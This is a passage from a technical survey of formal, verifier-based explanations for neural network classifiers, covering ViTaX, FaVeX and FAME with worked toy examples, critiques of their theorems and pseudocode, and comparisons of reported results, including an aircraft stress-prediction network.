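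Another approach still works with individual pixels but considers only one rival class. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, but VeriX has to rule out both. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the rival. Their system, ViTaX, ranks pixels by the gradient of the rival's score, *most* sensitive first. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels from the top of the list that can vary without the rival winning. This takes about 10 queries for 784 pixels.

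ViTaX therefore returns a free set of pixels with respect to one rival, while VeriX returns the pixels that must stay fixed. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the rival, ViTaX highlights one side of the arrow's shaft and certifies that changes of up to ε there will not make the network classify the sign as "turn right", though they could still cause other mistakes.

This difference undermines the main size comparison. Wang and colleagues report 121 pixels for ViTaX on MNIST against 472 for VeriX, and count the smaller number as better. But the 472 are the pixels VeriX keeps fixed, which leaves 312 free against every rival class, while the 121 are the pixels ViTaX frees against only one. A smaller free set is a weaker certificate. In their own test of verifiers, an exact method certified 130 pixels on average and a looser one certified 111 because it could prove less. ViTaX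 is faster, at 12 seconds against 700, though much of the speedup comes from certifying less.

For larger networks, including one with almost 700,000 parameters, Wang and colleagues used the CP-Star verifier and kept the time under 70 seconds. The paper they cite for CP-Star describes a probabilistic analysis, so those results are not proofs in the sense that VeriX's are. Targeting also does not answer the objection about realism, because the chosen pixels still vary independently within a box.

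## FaVeX: explanations from a verifier that sometimes gives no answer

VeriX (Wu et al.) fixes an input when its query times out, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterexample. The explanation therefore doesn't show which inputs are there only because the verifier was too slow. This is a minor problem on networks with a few dozen ReLU units, but on larger ones it can affect the whole explanation.

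In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) ran this standard method on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. For three CIFAR-10 photographs, it fixed an average of 731 of the 1,024 pixels and took seven hours per image. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the fixed pixels, so the results did not show that any of them had to stay fixed.

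De Palma and colleagues propose a new kind of explanation that lists the undecided inputs separately. They also present FaVeX, an algorithm that computes both the new kind and the standard kind faster.

### Letting undecided inputs vary

The new explanation sorts the inputs into three groups. Invariants are inputs that the verifier has certified as a free set. Counterfactuals are inputs whose test produced a counterexample, and unknowns are those whose test produced neither a proof nor a counterexample. The counterfactuals and unknowns together form the explanation.

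FaVeX tests inputs by deletion, as VeriX does. When the verifier leaves an input undecided, VeriX holds that input at its original value in later queries, while FaVeX lets it vary along with the invariants and the input being tested. This enlarges the region that could contain a counterexample, so the verifier finds counterexamples more often.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference on a network with nine inputs and four ReLU units, trained on breast cancer data. Each input can change by up to 0.6, and both methods test the inputs in numerical order.

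| Input tested | Undecided inputs stay fixed | Undecided inputs vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof each time | proof each time |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | no answer | no answer |
| 8 | proof | counterexample |
| 9 | no answer | counterexample |
| Explanation | 6, 7, 9 | 6, 8, 9 (counterfactuals) and 7 (unknown) |

Four ReLU units give at most 16 cases to check, so a complete verifier could easily answer all of these queries. The unanswered ones represent the hard queries that larger networks produce.

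The two runs agree until input 8. While input 7 stays fixed, the verifier can prove that input 8 can be added to the invariants. When input 7 varies too, the decision can flip, so input 8 becomes a counterfactual. The new explanation has four inputs instead of three. De Palma and colleagues argue that it is still more informative because it separates the counterfactuals, which they consider more important to the decision, from the unknown inputs.

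### A gap between the definition and the algorithm

De Palma and colleagues call an explanation verifier-optimal if it meets three conditions:

1. The verifier proves that the invariants form a free set, but cannot prove this if any other single input joins them.
2. The verifier reaches no answer when the invariants and unknowns all vary.
3. The verifier finds a counterexample when any one counterfactual varies along with the invariants and unknowns.

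(If there are no unknowns, condition 2 has to be skipped, because it would contradict condition 1.)

The paper's Theorem 5 states that FaVeX always returns a verifier-optimal explanation, but the paper's own example contradicts this. FaVeX returns inputs 1 to 5 as the invariants, although the other run shows that the same verifier can certify inputs 1 to 5 together with input 8. The set of invariants is therefore not maximal, and condition 1 fails. According to the proof, the result meets the conditions "by construction", but FaVeX includes the unknowns in every query, while condition 1 is about the invariants alone.

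The same thing happens in the three-input example network from earlier sections, where every step can be checked by hand. Suppose the verifier uses recomputed interval bounds for its proofs and looks for counterexamples at the corners of the box. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], and FaVeX tests x2, then x3, then x1.

- With x2 free, the interval bound on the margin is 0.7, so x2 becomes an invariant.
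- With x2 and x3 free, the interval bound is −0.3. The true minimum is 0.7, so there is no counterexample to find, and x3 becomes an unknown.
- With all three free, the search finds (−1, 1, −1), where the margin is −0.3. So x1 becomes a counterfactual.

But the interval bound for x1 and x2 together is 0.2, so this verifier can certify them as a free set. The standard method would therefore return {x3}, which is minimal, while FaVeX returns {x1, x3}.

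The labels are also misleading here. Labelling x1 and x2 as invariants and x3 as a counterfactual would meet the definition, but FaVeX labels x1 a counterfactual and x3 an unknown. In the nine-input example, the definition allows inputs 1 to 5 and 8 as invariants, 6 and 7 as counterfactuals and 9 as the unknown, assuming the verifier can find a counterexample again when more inputs vary. This labelling makes input 7 a counterfactual, although De Palma and colleagues describe it as less important.

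The error does not affect the guarantee for the invariants. FaVeX adds an input to the invariants only after a proof that covers it and all earlier invariants, so fixing the remaining inputs still guarantees the decision. If the verifier is complete, there are no unknowns, and FaVeX returns a minimal explanation, as ordinary deletion does. If the verifier is incomplete, the explanation may contain inputs that the same verifier could have freed.

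An algorithm could meet the definition by first running the standard method, which gives a maximal set of invariants, and then sorting the other inputs into counterfactuals and unknowns. But it would have to run all the slow queries that FaVeX avoids. Avoiding them seems to lose little in practice, since the new explanations were less than 3% larger than the standard ones in the experiments.

### What a counterfactual label proves

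The counterexample for a counterfactual may also change every unknown. It proves that this input and the unknowns cannot all be added to the invariants, so at least one must stay fixed, but it doesn't show which one.

The labels depend on the traversal order too. An input late in the order is tested with more unknowns varying, so it is more likely to become a counterfactual. De Palma and colleagues compared two orders on a CIFAR-10 network with about 24,600 ReLU units. The explanations were almost the same size, at 462 and 466 pixels, but one order gave 210 counterfactuals and the other 251. This makes it hard to read the labels as a ranking of importance. They note this dependence, and they use a few example images to support their view that counterfactuals are easier to interpret.

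Once there is an unknown, the invariants mostly stop growing. A later input can join them only if the verifier proves that it can vary together with all the unknowns, and such a proof would free the unknowns as well. (As published, FaVeX would add only the new input and leave the unknowns in the explanation.)

### How FaVeX saves time

Like VeriX+, FaVeX first tests inputs in batches and halves any batch that fails. It allows a batch a tenth of the time it allows a single input. When a batch has shrunk to one input and that input fails too, FaVeX tests all the remaining inputs one at a time.

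This works well if most of the inputs that can vary come first in the order. Suppose the first 600 of 784 pixels can vary and the rest cannot. Binary search takes about 15 queries to reach the first pixel that must stay fixed, and FaVeX then makes 183 single tests. If it continued with batches, nearly every batch would fail, and it would have to split them down to single pixels anyway. (The printed pseudocode halves the full list of inputs instead of the batch that failed, which could repeat forever. The text makes the intended step clear.)

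**Searching near the last attempt.** Successive queries differ by only one input, so a point that nearly changed the decision in one query is a good place to start searching in the next. FaVeX keeps the earlier inputs at the values they had at that point and varies only the new input.

In the three-input network, suppose x1 and x2 are free and the last search ended at (−1, 1, 0), where the margin is 0.7. To test x3, FaVeX keeps x1 at −1 and x2 at 1 and varies only x3. At x3 = −1 the margin is −0.3, so trying the two ends of x3's interval is enough to find a counterexample.

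De Palma and colleagues first run an attack that takes little compute over the whole domain. If it fails, they run 128 restricted searches in parallel, some starting from the ends of the new input's range and the rest from random values. If these also fail, they use branch and bound. Because a restricted search evaluates the real network at each point, any counterexample it reports is real, though it can miss counterexamples.

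**Reusing branches.** FaVeX saves the final cases of each branch-and-bound search and starts the next query from them. In the nine-input example, the proof that inputs 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together splits on one hidden unit, then splits one of the two cases on a second unit, which leaves three cases. The next query adds input 9 and starts from those three.

Reusing splits is sound because the value entering a unit is either negative or not, whichever inputs vary. The three cases therefore still cover every possibility, although the verifier has to bound each one again. The idea comes from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses splits when someone updates a network's weights. Too many old splits can hinder verification, so FaVeX discards them above a set number. It also discards them after a single-input query times out, since they would probably cause another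 timeout.

VeriX+ ranks inputs by how low the predicted class's score can fall when each input varies alone. FaVeX ranks them by how low the margin between that score and a rival class's score can fall. Suppose varying pixel A can lower the predicted class's score by 1 but always lowers every rival's score by the same amount, while varying pixel B can only raise a rival's score by 1. VeriX+ would test B first, although only B can reduce a margin.

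The change helped little overall. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLU units, it reduced the average explanation from 223 pixels to 204. On an MNIST network of the same kind, the VeriX+ order gave 77 pixels, while the margin order gave 83 with interval bounds and 102 with α-CROWN. As in EVA's experiments, better bounds did not always give a better ranking.

### Which parts helped

De Palma and colleagues used the same verifier for every method, the OVAL branch-and-bound framework with α,β-CROWN's bounds, so the differences in time come from the algorithms and not from the software behind VeriX or VeriX+.

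The experiments used four network designs. FC-10x2 and FC-50x2 are fully connected, with 20 and 100 ReLU units respectively. CNN-3 and CNN-7 are convolutional, with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLU units. The next table gives average times in seconds. Each column from "Branch reuse" onwards adds one part to the method used in the column on its left. The averages for the fully connected networks are over standard explanations for 100 images each. Those for the convolutional networks are over the new kind of explanation, for 10 images on CNN-3 and 3 on CNN-7.

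| Network and data | One at a time | Binary search | Branch reuse | Restricted search | Single tests after a failure (FaVeX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2, MNIST | 183 | 65 | not used | 26 | 21 |
| FC-10x2, GTSRB | 518 | 345 | not used | 56 | 26 |
| FC-50x2, MNIST | 243 | 146 | not used | 58 | 48 |
| FC-50x2, GTSRB | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |
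| CNN-3, MNIST | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, FaVeX returned explanations the same size as those from binary search. It was 13 to 16 times faster on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and about 3 times faster on MNIST. The restricted search saved more time than FaVeX's other new parts. Branch reuse cut the time by over 40% in the two cases where FaVeX used it. In the other three, an exact solver handled each query without splitting, so there were no branches to reuse.

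On the large networks, by contrast, branch reuse made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLU units, which makes a split that helps one query unlikely to help the next. Binary search was usually slower than testing inputs one at a time, because the explanations were large and most batches failed. Switching to single tests was the only part that saved time in all four cases.

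The restricted search helped on MNIST, where it also found more counterexamples. For CNN-7, the average number of counterfactuals there rose from 151 to 196. The restricted search made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the full FaVeX method was only 5% faster on CNN-7 than testing inputs one at a time. That comparison used three images, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Standard and new explanations compared

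On the large networks, the new definition saved more time than the faster algorithm did. The next table compares explanations under the two definitions, all computed by FaVeX with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Sizes are in pixels.

| Network and data | Images | Standard: size | Standard: counterfactuals | Standard: seconds | New: size | New: counterfactuals | New: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
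| CNN-3, MNIST | 10 | 248 | 0 | 2,690 | 255 | 160 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 461 | 0 | 8,984 | 462 | 210 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 3 | 452 | 0 | 14,318 | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 731 | 0 | 25,487 | 733 | 467 | 6,533 |

The new explanations took between an eighth and a third as long as the standard ones. A counterexample ends a query at once, whereas an undecided query runs until the verifier stops without an answer. The verifier often stopped before the time limit, since 248 queries of 60 seconds each would take over four hours, but the standard explanations for CNN-3 on MNIST took 45 minutes on average.

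The difference in counterfactuals is less impressive than it looks, because the two methods use the verifier to search for different counterexamples. The standard method allows a counterexample to change only the invariants and one other pixel. The new kind of explanation also allows it to change all the unknowns, which averaged 94 for CNN-3 on MNIST. The 160 counterfactuals in that case therefore do not show that 160 of the standard explanation's pixels were necessary.

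### Networks trained to be verifiable

Both convolutional designs had an advantage over most networks because they were trained to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues took the CNN-7 networks from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), an earlier paper by De Palma and five others, and trained CNN-3 in the same way.

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the training examples, called its loss. Adversarial training uses the loss on altered examples that an attack finds, and certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss within the perturbation domain. *Expressive Losses* combines the two. One version, MTL-IBP, minimises

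(1 − w)·(adversarial loss) + w·(certified bound on the loss)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and the bound comes from interval propagation. A higher w puts more emphasis on what a verifier can prove. With careful tuning, such combinations improved both ordinary and certified accuracy over earlier results on two sets of photographs, TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet.

De Palma and colleagues explained the networks at larger values of ε than they used in training. They trained the MNIST networks at 0.2 and explained them at 0.25. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and explained CNN-3 at 8/255 and CNN-7 at 16/255. A larger ε can be necessary to get any explanation, but it takes the networks beyond the range where training made them easy to verify. This probably accounts for some of the unknowns.

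The experiments do not include a large network with ordinary training. Bounds on such networks are usually looser, so FaVeX would probably certify fewer invariants. The two fully connected designs had ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but have at most 100 ReLU units.

Some queries remain hard even after certified training. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with 60 queries about six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. A leading verifier could not settle some of these queries even with a large time budget. An explanation for a single image can need hundreds of queries, and even with FaVeX it took over an hour on CNN-7.

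De Palma and colleagues suggest studying how training affects explanations, and designing training methods that make networks both accurate and easy to explain. A benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe could be a starting point. Its networks all have seven layers of 250 units, but were trained either in the ordinary way or with one of two methods meant to make verification easier. Running FaVeX on all three kinds would separate the effect of training from that of network size.

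## FAME: certifying many irrelevant inputs from one set of bounds

VeriX and FaVeX run a new verification query for every input or batch they test, and their results depend on the test order. FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations), which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, can certify many inputs with one query. The coefficients of a linear bound give how much each input can lower it. FAME uses them to choose a large group of inputs and certify, without further queries, that they can all vary together.

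### The batch certificate

Let v be the original point. For each rival class i, CROWN provides a linear lower bound on the margin g_i that holds throughout the perturbation domain:

g_i(x) ≥ a_i1·x_1 + … + a_in·x_n + b_i

The baseline B_i is the value of this bound at v. The quantity c_ij is the most that input j can lower the bound by moving within its range. For an input that can move by ε in either direction, c_ij = ε·|a_ij|. If an input can move only one way, such as a black pixel that can only become brighter, and that movement raises the bound, then c_ij = 0.

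FAME certifies a set A of inputs as free if, for every rival class i,

B_i − (sum of c_ij over all j in A) > 0

To see why this is sound, take any point x in the domain that differs from v only in the inputs in A. The linear bound holds at x. Moving from v to x changes the bound by the sum of a_ij·(x_j − v_j) over the inputs in A, and no term of that sum is below −c_ij. So g_i(x) is at least the left-hand side above, which is positive. Every margin therefore stays positive, and A is a free set. (Boumazouza and colleagues write the certificate with the signs reversed and accept a worst case of exactly zero, which would allow a tie between two classes.)

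Testing inputs separately cannot justify freeing them together, as the margin 1 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) showed in the first section. Because the bound is linear, the amounts by which freeing each input can lower it can be added up. Any drop in the margin that occurs only when inputs change together is covered by a lower baseline instead. For the margin above, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the linear bound is −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. Its baseline at (0, 0) is 0, although the true margin there is 1, so the certificate frees neither input.

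The three-input example network has only one rival class. Its whole-box bound was x1 + 0.5·x3 + 1.2, so the baseline is 1.2, and freeing x1, x2 or x3 lowers it by up to 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively. The certificate shows that x2 and x3 can be freed together, with a margin of 0.7, but certifying x1 and x3 together requires recomputing the bounds.

### Filling a knapsack

The larger the free set, the smaller the explanation, so FAME searches for the largest set that passes the certificate. This is a knapsack problem in which each input is an item of equal value and the baseline is the capacity. With several rival classes, each has its own capacity, and the chosen inputs must fit within all of them.

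With two classes there is only one capacity, and it is optimal to free the inputs that use the least of it first. In the example network, FAME frees x2, which uses none of the capacity, then x3, which uses 0.5. The remaining 0.7 is too little to free x1, so the explanation is {x1}.

With more classes the problem is NP-hard, because freeing an input may use little of the capacity for one rival class and much of that for another. FAME can use a mixed-integer solver, which finds the best answer but can be slow, or a greedy rule. The greedy rule calculates what share of each class's capacity freeing an input would use, and ranks inputs by their largest share, from smallest to largest. It then goes down the list and frees each input that fits within the remaining capacity for every class.

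Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with capacities of 10 and 20.

| Input | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees C, then A. That leaves 5 units for class 1, which is not enough for B. No method could free all three, because together they need 12 units for class 1.

The greedy rule can miss the best set. Suppose both capacities are 10 and three inputs use (4, 4), (7, 0) and (0, 7) of them. The rule frees the first input because its largest share is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the others. Neither of the others then fits, although both would have fit without the first.

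### Limiting how many inputs change

Bounds for the whole box are loose, and in a deep network the baseline can be negative, in which case FAME cannot free anything.

FAME therefore also computes bounds for a smaller domain, in which at most m inputs change, without specifying which. Xu and colleagues had used the same kind of limit for replaced words. It narrows the ranges inside the network. In the example network with m = 1, the value x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 stays within [0, 2] instead of [−0.5, 2.5], because x1 and x2 cannot both change. The value x2 − x3 stays within [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2]. The first ReLU is now exact, the second has a closer upper line, and the bound becomes

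g ≥ x1 + 0.5·x3 + 1.7

The costs are the same as before, but the baseline has risen from 1.2 to 1.7.

These bounds hold only where at most m inputs differ from v, so a batch must not contain more than m inputs. With a larger batch, the soundness proof fails at its first step because the point x may lie outside the domain. Without the size limit, FAME would free all three inputs, because their costs add up to 1.5, which is less than 1.7. But changing all three can lower the margin to −0.3.

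The printed pseudocode can exceed this limit by one, because it checks that the batch has at most m inputs before adding another. For example, take the margin 1 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with m = 1. The ReLU stays at 0 when at most one input changes, so the baseline is 1 and both costs are 0. The pseudocode would therefore free both inputs, although setting both to 1 lowers the margin to −1. Requiring the batch to have fewer than m inputs before each addition fixes the error.

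A small m gives tighter bounds but smaller batches. FAME tries every m, from 1 to the number of inputs that are still fixed, and keeps the largest batch it finds.

### Repeating the search

After freeing a batch of inputs, FAME repeats the process on a new domain in which all the freed inputs can vary, plus at most m of the others. When no value of m lets it free another input, it tests the remaining inputs one at a time with fresh bounds.

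A network with four inputs shows why the repetition helps. Its margin is

1 − 3·ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

so it ignores x1 and x4 completely. The point is (0, 0, 0, 0), each input can vary over [−1, 1], and FAME breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered input.

| Step | Inputs that may vary | Baseline | Newly freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, m = 2 or more | any two or more | −0.5 | none |
| Round 1, m = 1 | any one | 1 | x1 |
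| Round 2, m = 1 | x1 and one other | 1 | x2 |
| Round 3, m = 1 | x1, x2 and one other | −0.5 | none |
| Single test of x3 | x1, x2, x3 | −0.5 | none |
| Single test of x4 | x1, x2, x4 | 1 | x4 |

Whenever x2 and x3 can both change, the ReLU relaxation makes the baseline negative. A single round over the whole box would therefore free nothing, not even the two inputs that the network ignores. FAME works through smaller domains and so frees everything except x3. The single test frees x4 because it is the first step after round 2 that holds x3 fixed.

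Later rounds must also count the costs of inputs freed earlier, since those inputs still vary. The pseudocode also leaves this out, because it begins each round with an empty batch and adds up only the costs of new inputs. In the three-input network, after freeing x2 and x3, it would compare x1's cost of 1 with the full baseline of 1.2 and free x1 too. It should compare that cost with the 0.7 that remains. Boumazouza and colleagues apply the certificate to the whole free set in their proofs, so the intended calculation is clear, but anyone implementing FAME from the pseudocode could produce false certificates.

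### What "minimal" means here

CROWN is incomplete, so FAME's explanation is minimal only in the sense that FAME cannot certify the removal of any other input with its bounds. A better verifier might show that more inputs can be removed. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore call the result an *abstract* minimal explanation.

The bounds raise a further problem, because removing two inputs together may work where removing either one alone fails. The paper gives a toy example of this. With fixed bounds, however, if a pair of inputs passes the certificate, each input also passes alone. An input can always stay at its original value, so the penalty for removing it is never negative, and adding it to a batch can never improve the result.

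It can happen when FAME recomputes the bounds, because a CROWN bound sometimes improves on a larger domain. Consider two black pixels, which start at 0 and can rise to 1, and the margin

0.9 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6) − x1 − x2

If only x1 varies, the value entering the ReLU ranges over [−0.6, 0.4]. The negative side is longer, so CROWN uses slope 0 for the lower line. The bound is then 0.9 − x1, which falls to −0.1, so x1 is not certifiable alone. The same happens if only x2 varies. If both vary, the range is [−0.6, 1.4], so CROWN uses slope 1. The bound is then 0.3 everywhere, so the pair of pixels is certifiable.

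FAME would find this pair because it tests batches first. But suppose we subtract 4·ReLU(x3) from the margin, with x3 starting at 0 and ranging over [−1, 1]. Every domain in which x3 can change then has a negative baseline, so the batch search finds nothing for any m. The single tests also fail, and FAME returns an explanation with all three inputs, even though CROWN can certify x1 and x2 together if x3 stays fixed.

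This also limits the paper's theorem that if FAME solves every knapsack problem exactly, its final free set cannot be extended at all. The proof assumes that the batch search would have found any larger certifiable free set. But the batch search uses bounds that hold for every possible choice of m further inputs, and these can be looser than bounds for one particular choice. The example above contradicts the theorem if "certifiable" allows recomputed bounds.

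FAME can still give a weaker guarantee, that no single remaining input passes its test, but it has to repeat the tests after each success because an input that failed earlier may pass once another is free. The appendix describes a version that restarts from the beginning of the list each time, which takes at most 307,720 bound computations for 784 pixels and usually far fewer. The main text instead suggests a VeriX+-style binary search with CROWN in place of the exact solver. A single pass of that search is faster but does not guarantee even this weaker kind of minimality.

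The single tests also follow a traversal order, so the paper's claim to eliminate the order applies only to the batch search. In that search, the choice of inputs depends on the relaxation. Any one input of the three-input network is a minimal explanation, and x1 and x3 lower the exact margin equally when each varies alone. FAME returns {x1} because CROWN's lines happen to give x1 a higher cost.

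The certificate shows only that the freed pixels belong to one particular free set, although a figure caption in the paper describes them as certified to have "no influence on the model's decision".

### Finishing with an exact verifier

FAME can add two steps to turn the result into a true minimal explanation. It first attacks the remaining inputs. If an attack finds a counterexample when input i varies along with the free set, i must stay fixed, as in VeriX. This conclusion doesn't depend on the others, so FAME can attack all the remaining inputs in parallel and fix every one for which an attack succeeds.

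VeriX+ then uses the exact verifier Marabou to test the inputs that the attacks leave undecided. It starts from FAME's free set and can only add to it. The final explanation is minimal, but it may be larger than one that VeriX+ would find from scratch.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+ on four of the small networks the VeriX+ researchers trained, each with 20 ReLU units. They allowed changes of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB. From 100 images, they excluded those where every pixel could vary at once and averaged over the rest. Sizes are in pixels and times in seconds.

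| Network | VeriX+ alone: size | Time | FAME alone: size | Time | FAME, then VeriX+: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 34 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138 |

With the exact steps included, explanations were smaller on three networks and 6% larger on the fourth. The speedup ranged from almost none to sixfold.

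The paper also reports a speedup of up to 25 times, based on the convolutional GTSRB network, where VeriX+ took 185 seconds and FAME without the exact steps took 7.4. VeriX+ proves that its explanation is minimal, but FAME does so only with the exact steps. Including them raised FAME's time to 138 seconds, only about 1.3 times faster than VeriX+, and left the average explanation size unchanged at 322.

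The exact steps removed few pixels on all four networks. Using numbers calculated from the average sizes, the next table shows how many pixels the attacks left undecided and how many of these VeriX+ then freed.

| Network | Undecided after the attacks | Freed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 11.9 | 0.1 |
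| GTSRB, convolutional | 219.6 | 0.0 |

The paper defines "distance to minimality" as the number of pixels in the abstract explanation that are not in the closest minimal one. The average distance it reports is actually the number of undecided pixels, which is an upper limit reached only if every undecided pixel can be removed. On the fully connected MNIST network, the reported distance is 44, but VeriX+ removed less than one pixel on average, so FAME's explanations were much closer to minimal than the reported figure suggests.

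FAME's advantage over VeriX+ in explanation size is less certain. In their own VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues report much smaller explanations for the two MNIST networks, with the same architectures, accuracies and ε.

| Network | VeriX+, original paper | VeriX+, rerun for FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 114 |
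| GTSRB, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 333 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 322 |

By the original figures, FAME's explanations are larger than those of VeriX+ on both MNIST networks. The two papers used different computers, which could explain differences in time but not in size. One possible cause is that Wu and colleagues limit each pixel to valid brightness values, so a black pixel can only become brighter, while Boumazouza and colleagues define a domain that extends equally in both directions. MNIST images are mostly black, so this would matter much more there than on traffic signs. Neither paper tests whether this is the cause.

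### Which parts of FAME helped

The greedy rule did almost as well as the mixed-integer solver. In a single round, its explanations were six to nine pixels larger on average, and it took about a tenth of the time. Over repeated rounds, it was about 1.6 to 2.4 times faster, and its explanations were slightly smaller than the solver's on both MNIST networks. They can be smaller because the best batch in one round doesn't always lead to the best final free set.

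Repetition mattered more, cutting the average explanation on the convolutional MNIST network from 190 pixels to 122. The limit on m also usually made explanations smaller.

The figures for the fully connected GTSRB network do not fit this pattern. The average explanation has 243 pixels after one round and 333 after repeated rounds, although repetition can only free more pixels and so shrink the explanation. One passage describes the single-round figures as sizes of the free set instead of the explanation. That would resolve the conflict, but it would also mean that the solver freed fewer pixels than the greedy rule on every network, even though the solver finds the largest batch that the bounds allow. The discrepancy may arise because the averages cover different images.

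### A deeper network

Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier from the verification competition. It has five convolutional layers and residual connections, which carry values past some layers and add them back in later. Its first layer alone has 2,048 ReLU units. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples with ε = 2/255, the same value that FAME used. Freeing a pixel here means letting all three of its colour values vary.

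VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME finished on every image it processed, using a single A100 graphics processor. The averages are over 100 images.

| Version of FAME | Pixels freed, of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| One round | 5.5 |
| Repeated rounds | 476 |
| Repeated rounds and single tests | 241 |

A single round took 51 seconds and certified almost no pixels, because the bounds for the whole domain were too loose. Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and certified nearly half the pixels as irrelevant. As in the four-input example, FAME could certify most of these pixels only when it limited how many others could change.

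The last row is puzzling because the single tests can only add to a free set, yet the full pipeline freed about half as many pixels as the repeated rounds alone. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the 241 as an average "across the full dataset" but do not explain the drop. The averages may cover different images, or one of them may count fixed pixels instead of free ones. The results show that FAME can certify a substantial part of an image on this network, but how large a part is unclear until the discrepancy is explained.

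According to FAME, these are probably the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. VeriX had already used linear bounds to explain larger networks, including one with about 106,000 ReLU units, but those networks had no residual connections. FAME suggests replacing CROWN with α-CROWN to narrow the remaining gap.

### Predicting stress in aircraft parts

Several of FAME's developers work at Airbus, where an earlier version of the method explained a network used in research on aircraft maintenance. Airlines tend to replace parts on a schedule that assumes the whole fleet has had similar, demanding use. Tailoring the schedule to each aircraft requires estimates of the stress on its parts, and the physical simulations that produce them are too slow for routine use. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues,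 2024) studies networks that stand in for these simulations. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 neurons and predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads on the aircraft. The paper describes the networks as research prototypes, less mature than the versions then in development.

The outputs are numbers, so the property to prove is local stability instead of an unchanged class. Each load can change by up to 5%. Each predicted stress must stay within 5% of its original value if that value has a magnitude above 10, and within 1 unit otherwise. The batch certificate applies directly. Each of the 81 stresses has an upper and a lower limit, so the knapsack has 162 capacities instead of one for each rival class.

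For a network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), attacks found stability violations at 448 of 1,000 test points. CROWN proved stability at 529 of the others, and an exact solver proved it at the remaining 23. Running the methods in that order took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the exact solver alone. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists explanations as one possible response to the poor stability, because they could reduce the number of inputs and outputs engineers have to deal with.

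*Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) gives preliminary results for such explanations. It compares three approaches: an exact solver alone; the sequence of attacks, CROWN and an exact solver; and that sequence with batch processing.

| | Exact solver alone | Sequence of methods | Sequence with batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads that stay fixed | 107 | 72 | 36 |
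| Time per explanation | 18 min 48 s | about 11 min | 2.14 s |
| Calls to the exact solver | 216 | 13 | 4 |

One set of bounds freed 176 of the 216 loads on average, so the slower methods had only 40 left to check. The average explanation contained 36 loads. If those 36 are exact, the other 180 can all be wrong by up to 5% at once without pushing any predicted stress outside its limits.

The gain was smaller on MNIST, where one set of bounds freed 286 of 784 pixels and the exact solver still had to handle 134 queries. The time per explanation fell from 3,877 seconds to 496, and explanation size went from 112 pixels to 111.

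If the exact solver answers every query and the order stays the same, adding faster methods in front of it should not change the result, and on MNIST it did not. The fall from 107 loads to 72 may have occurred because the solver ran out of time on some of the aircraft queries, or because the order changed. In either case, part of the reduction from 107 to 36 may not come from freeing inputs in batches.

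## Abstracted networks and additive models: making irrelevance cheaper to prove

FAME saves time by certifying many inputs with one set of bounds. Another way to save time is to change the network that the verifier has to bound. A verifier can analyse a smaller network whose outputs enclose those of the original, so any free set it certifies there is also free in the original. Alternatively, developers can build the classifier as a sum of one-input functions, which makes even the smallest explanation practical to compute.

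### Replacing neurons with intervals

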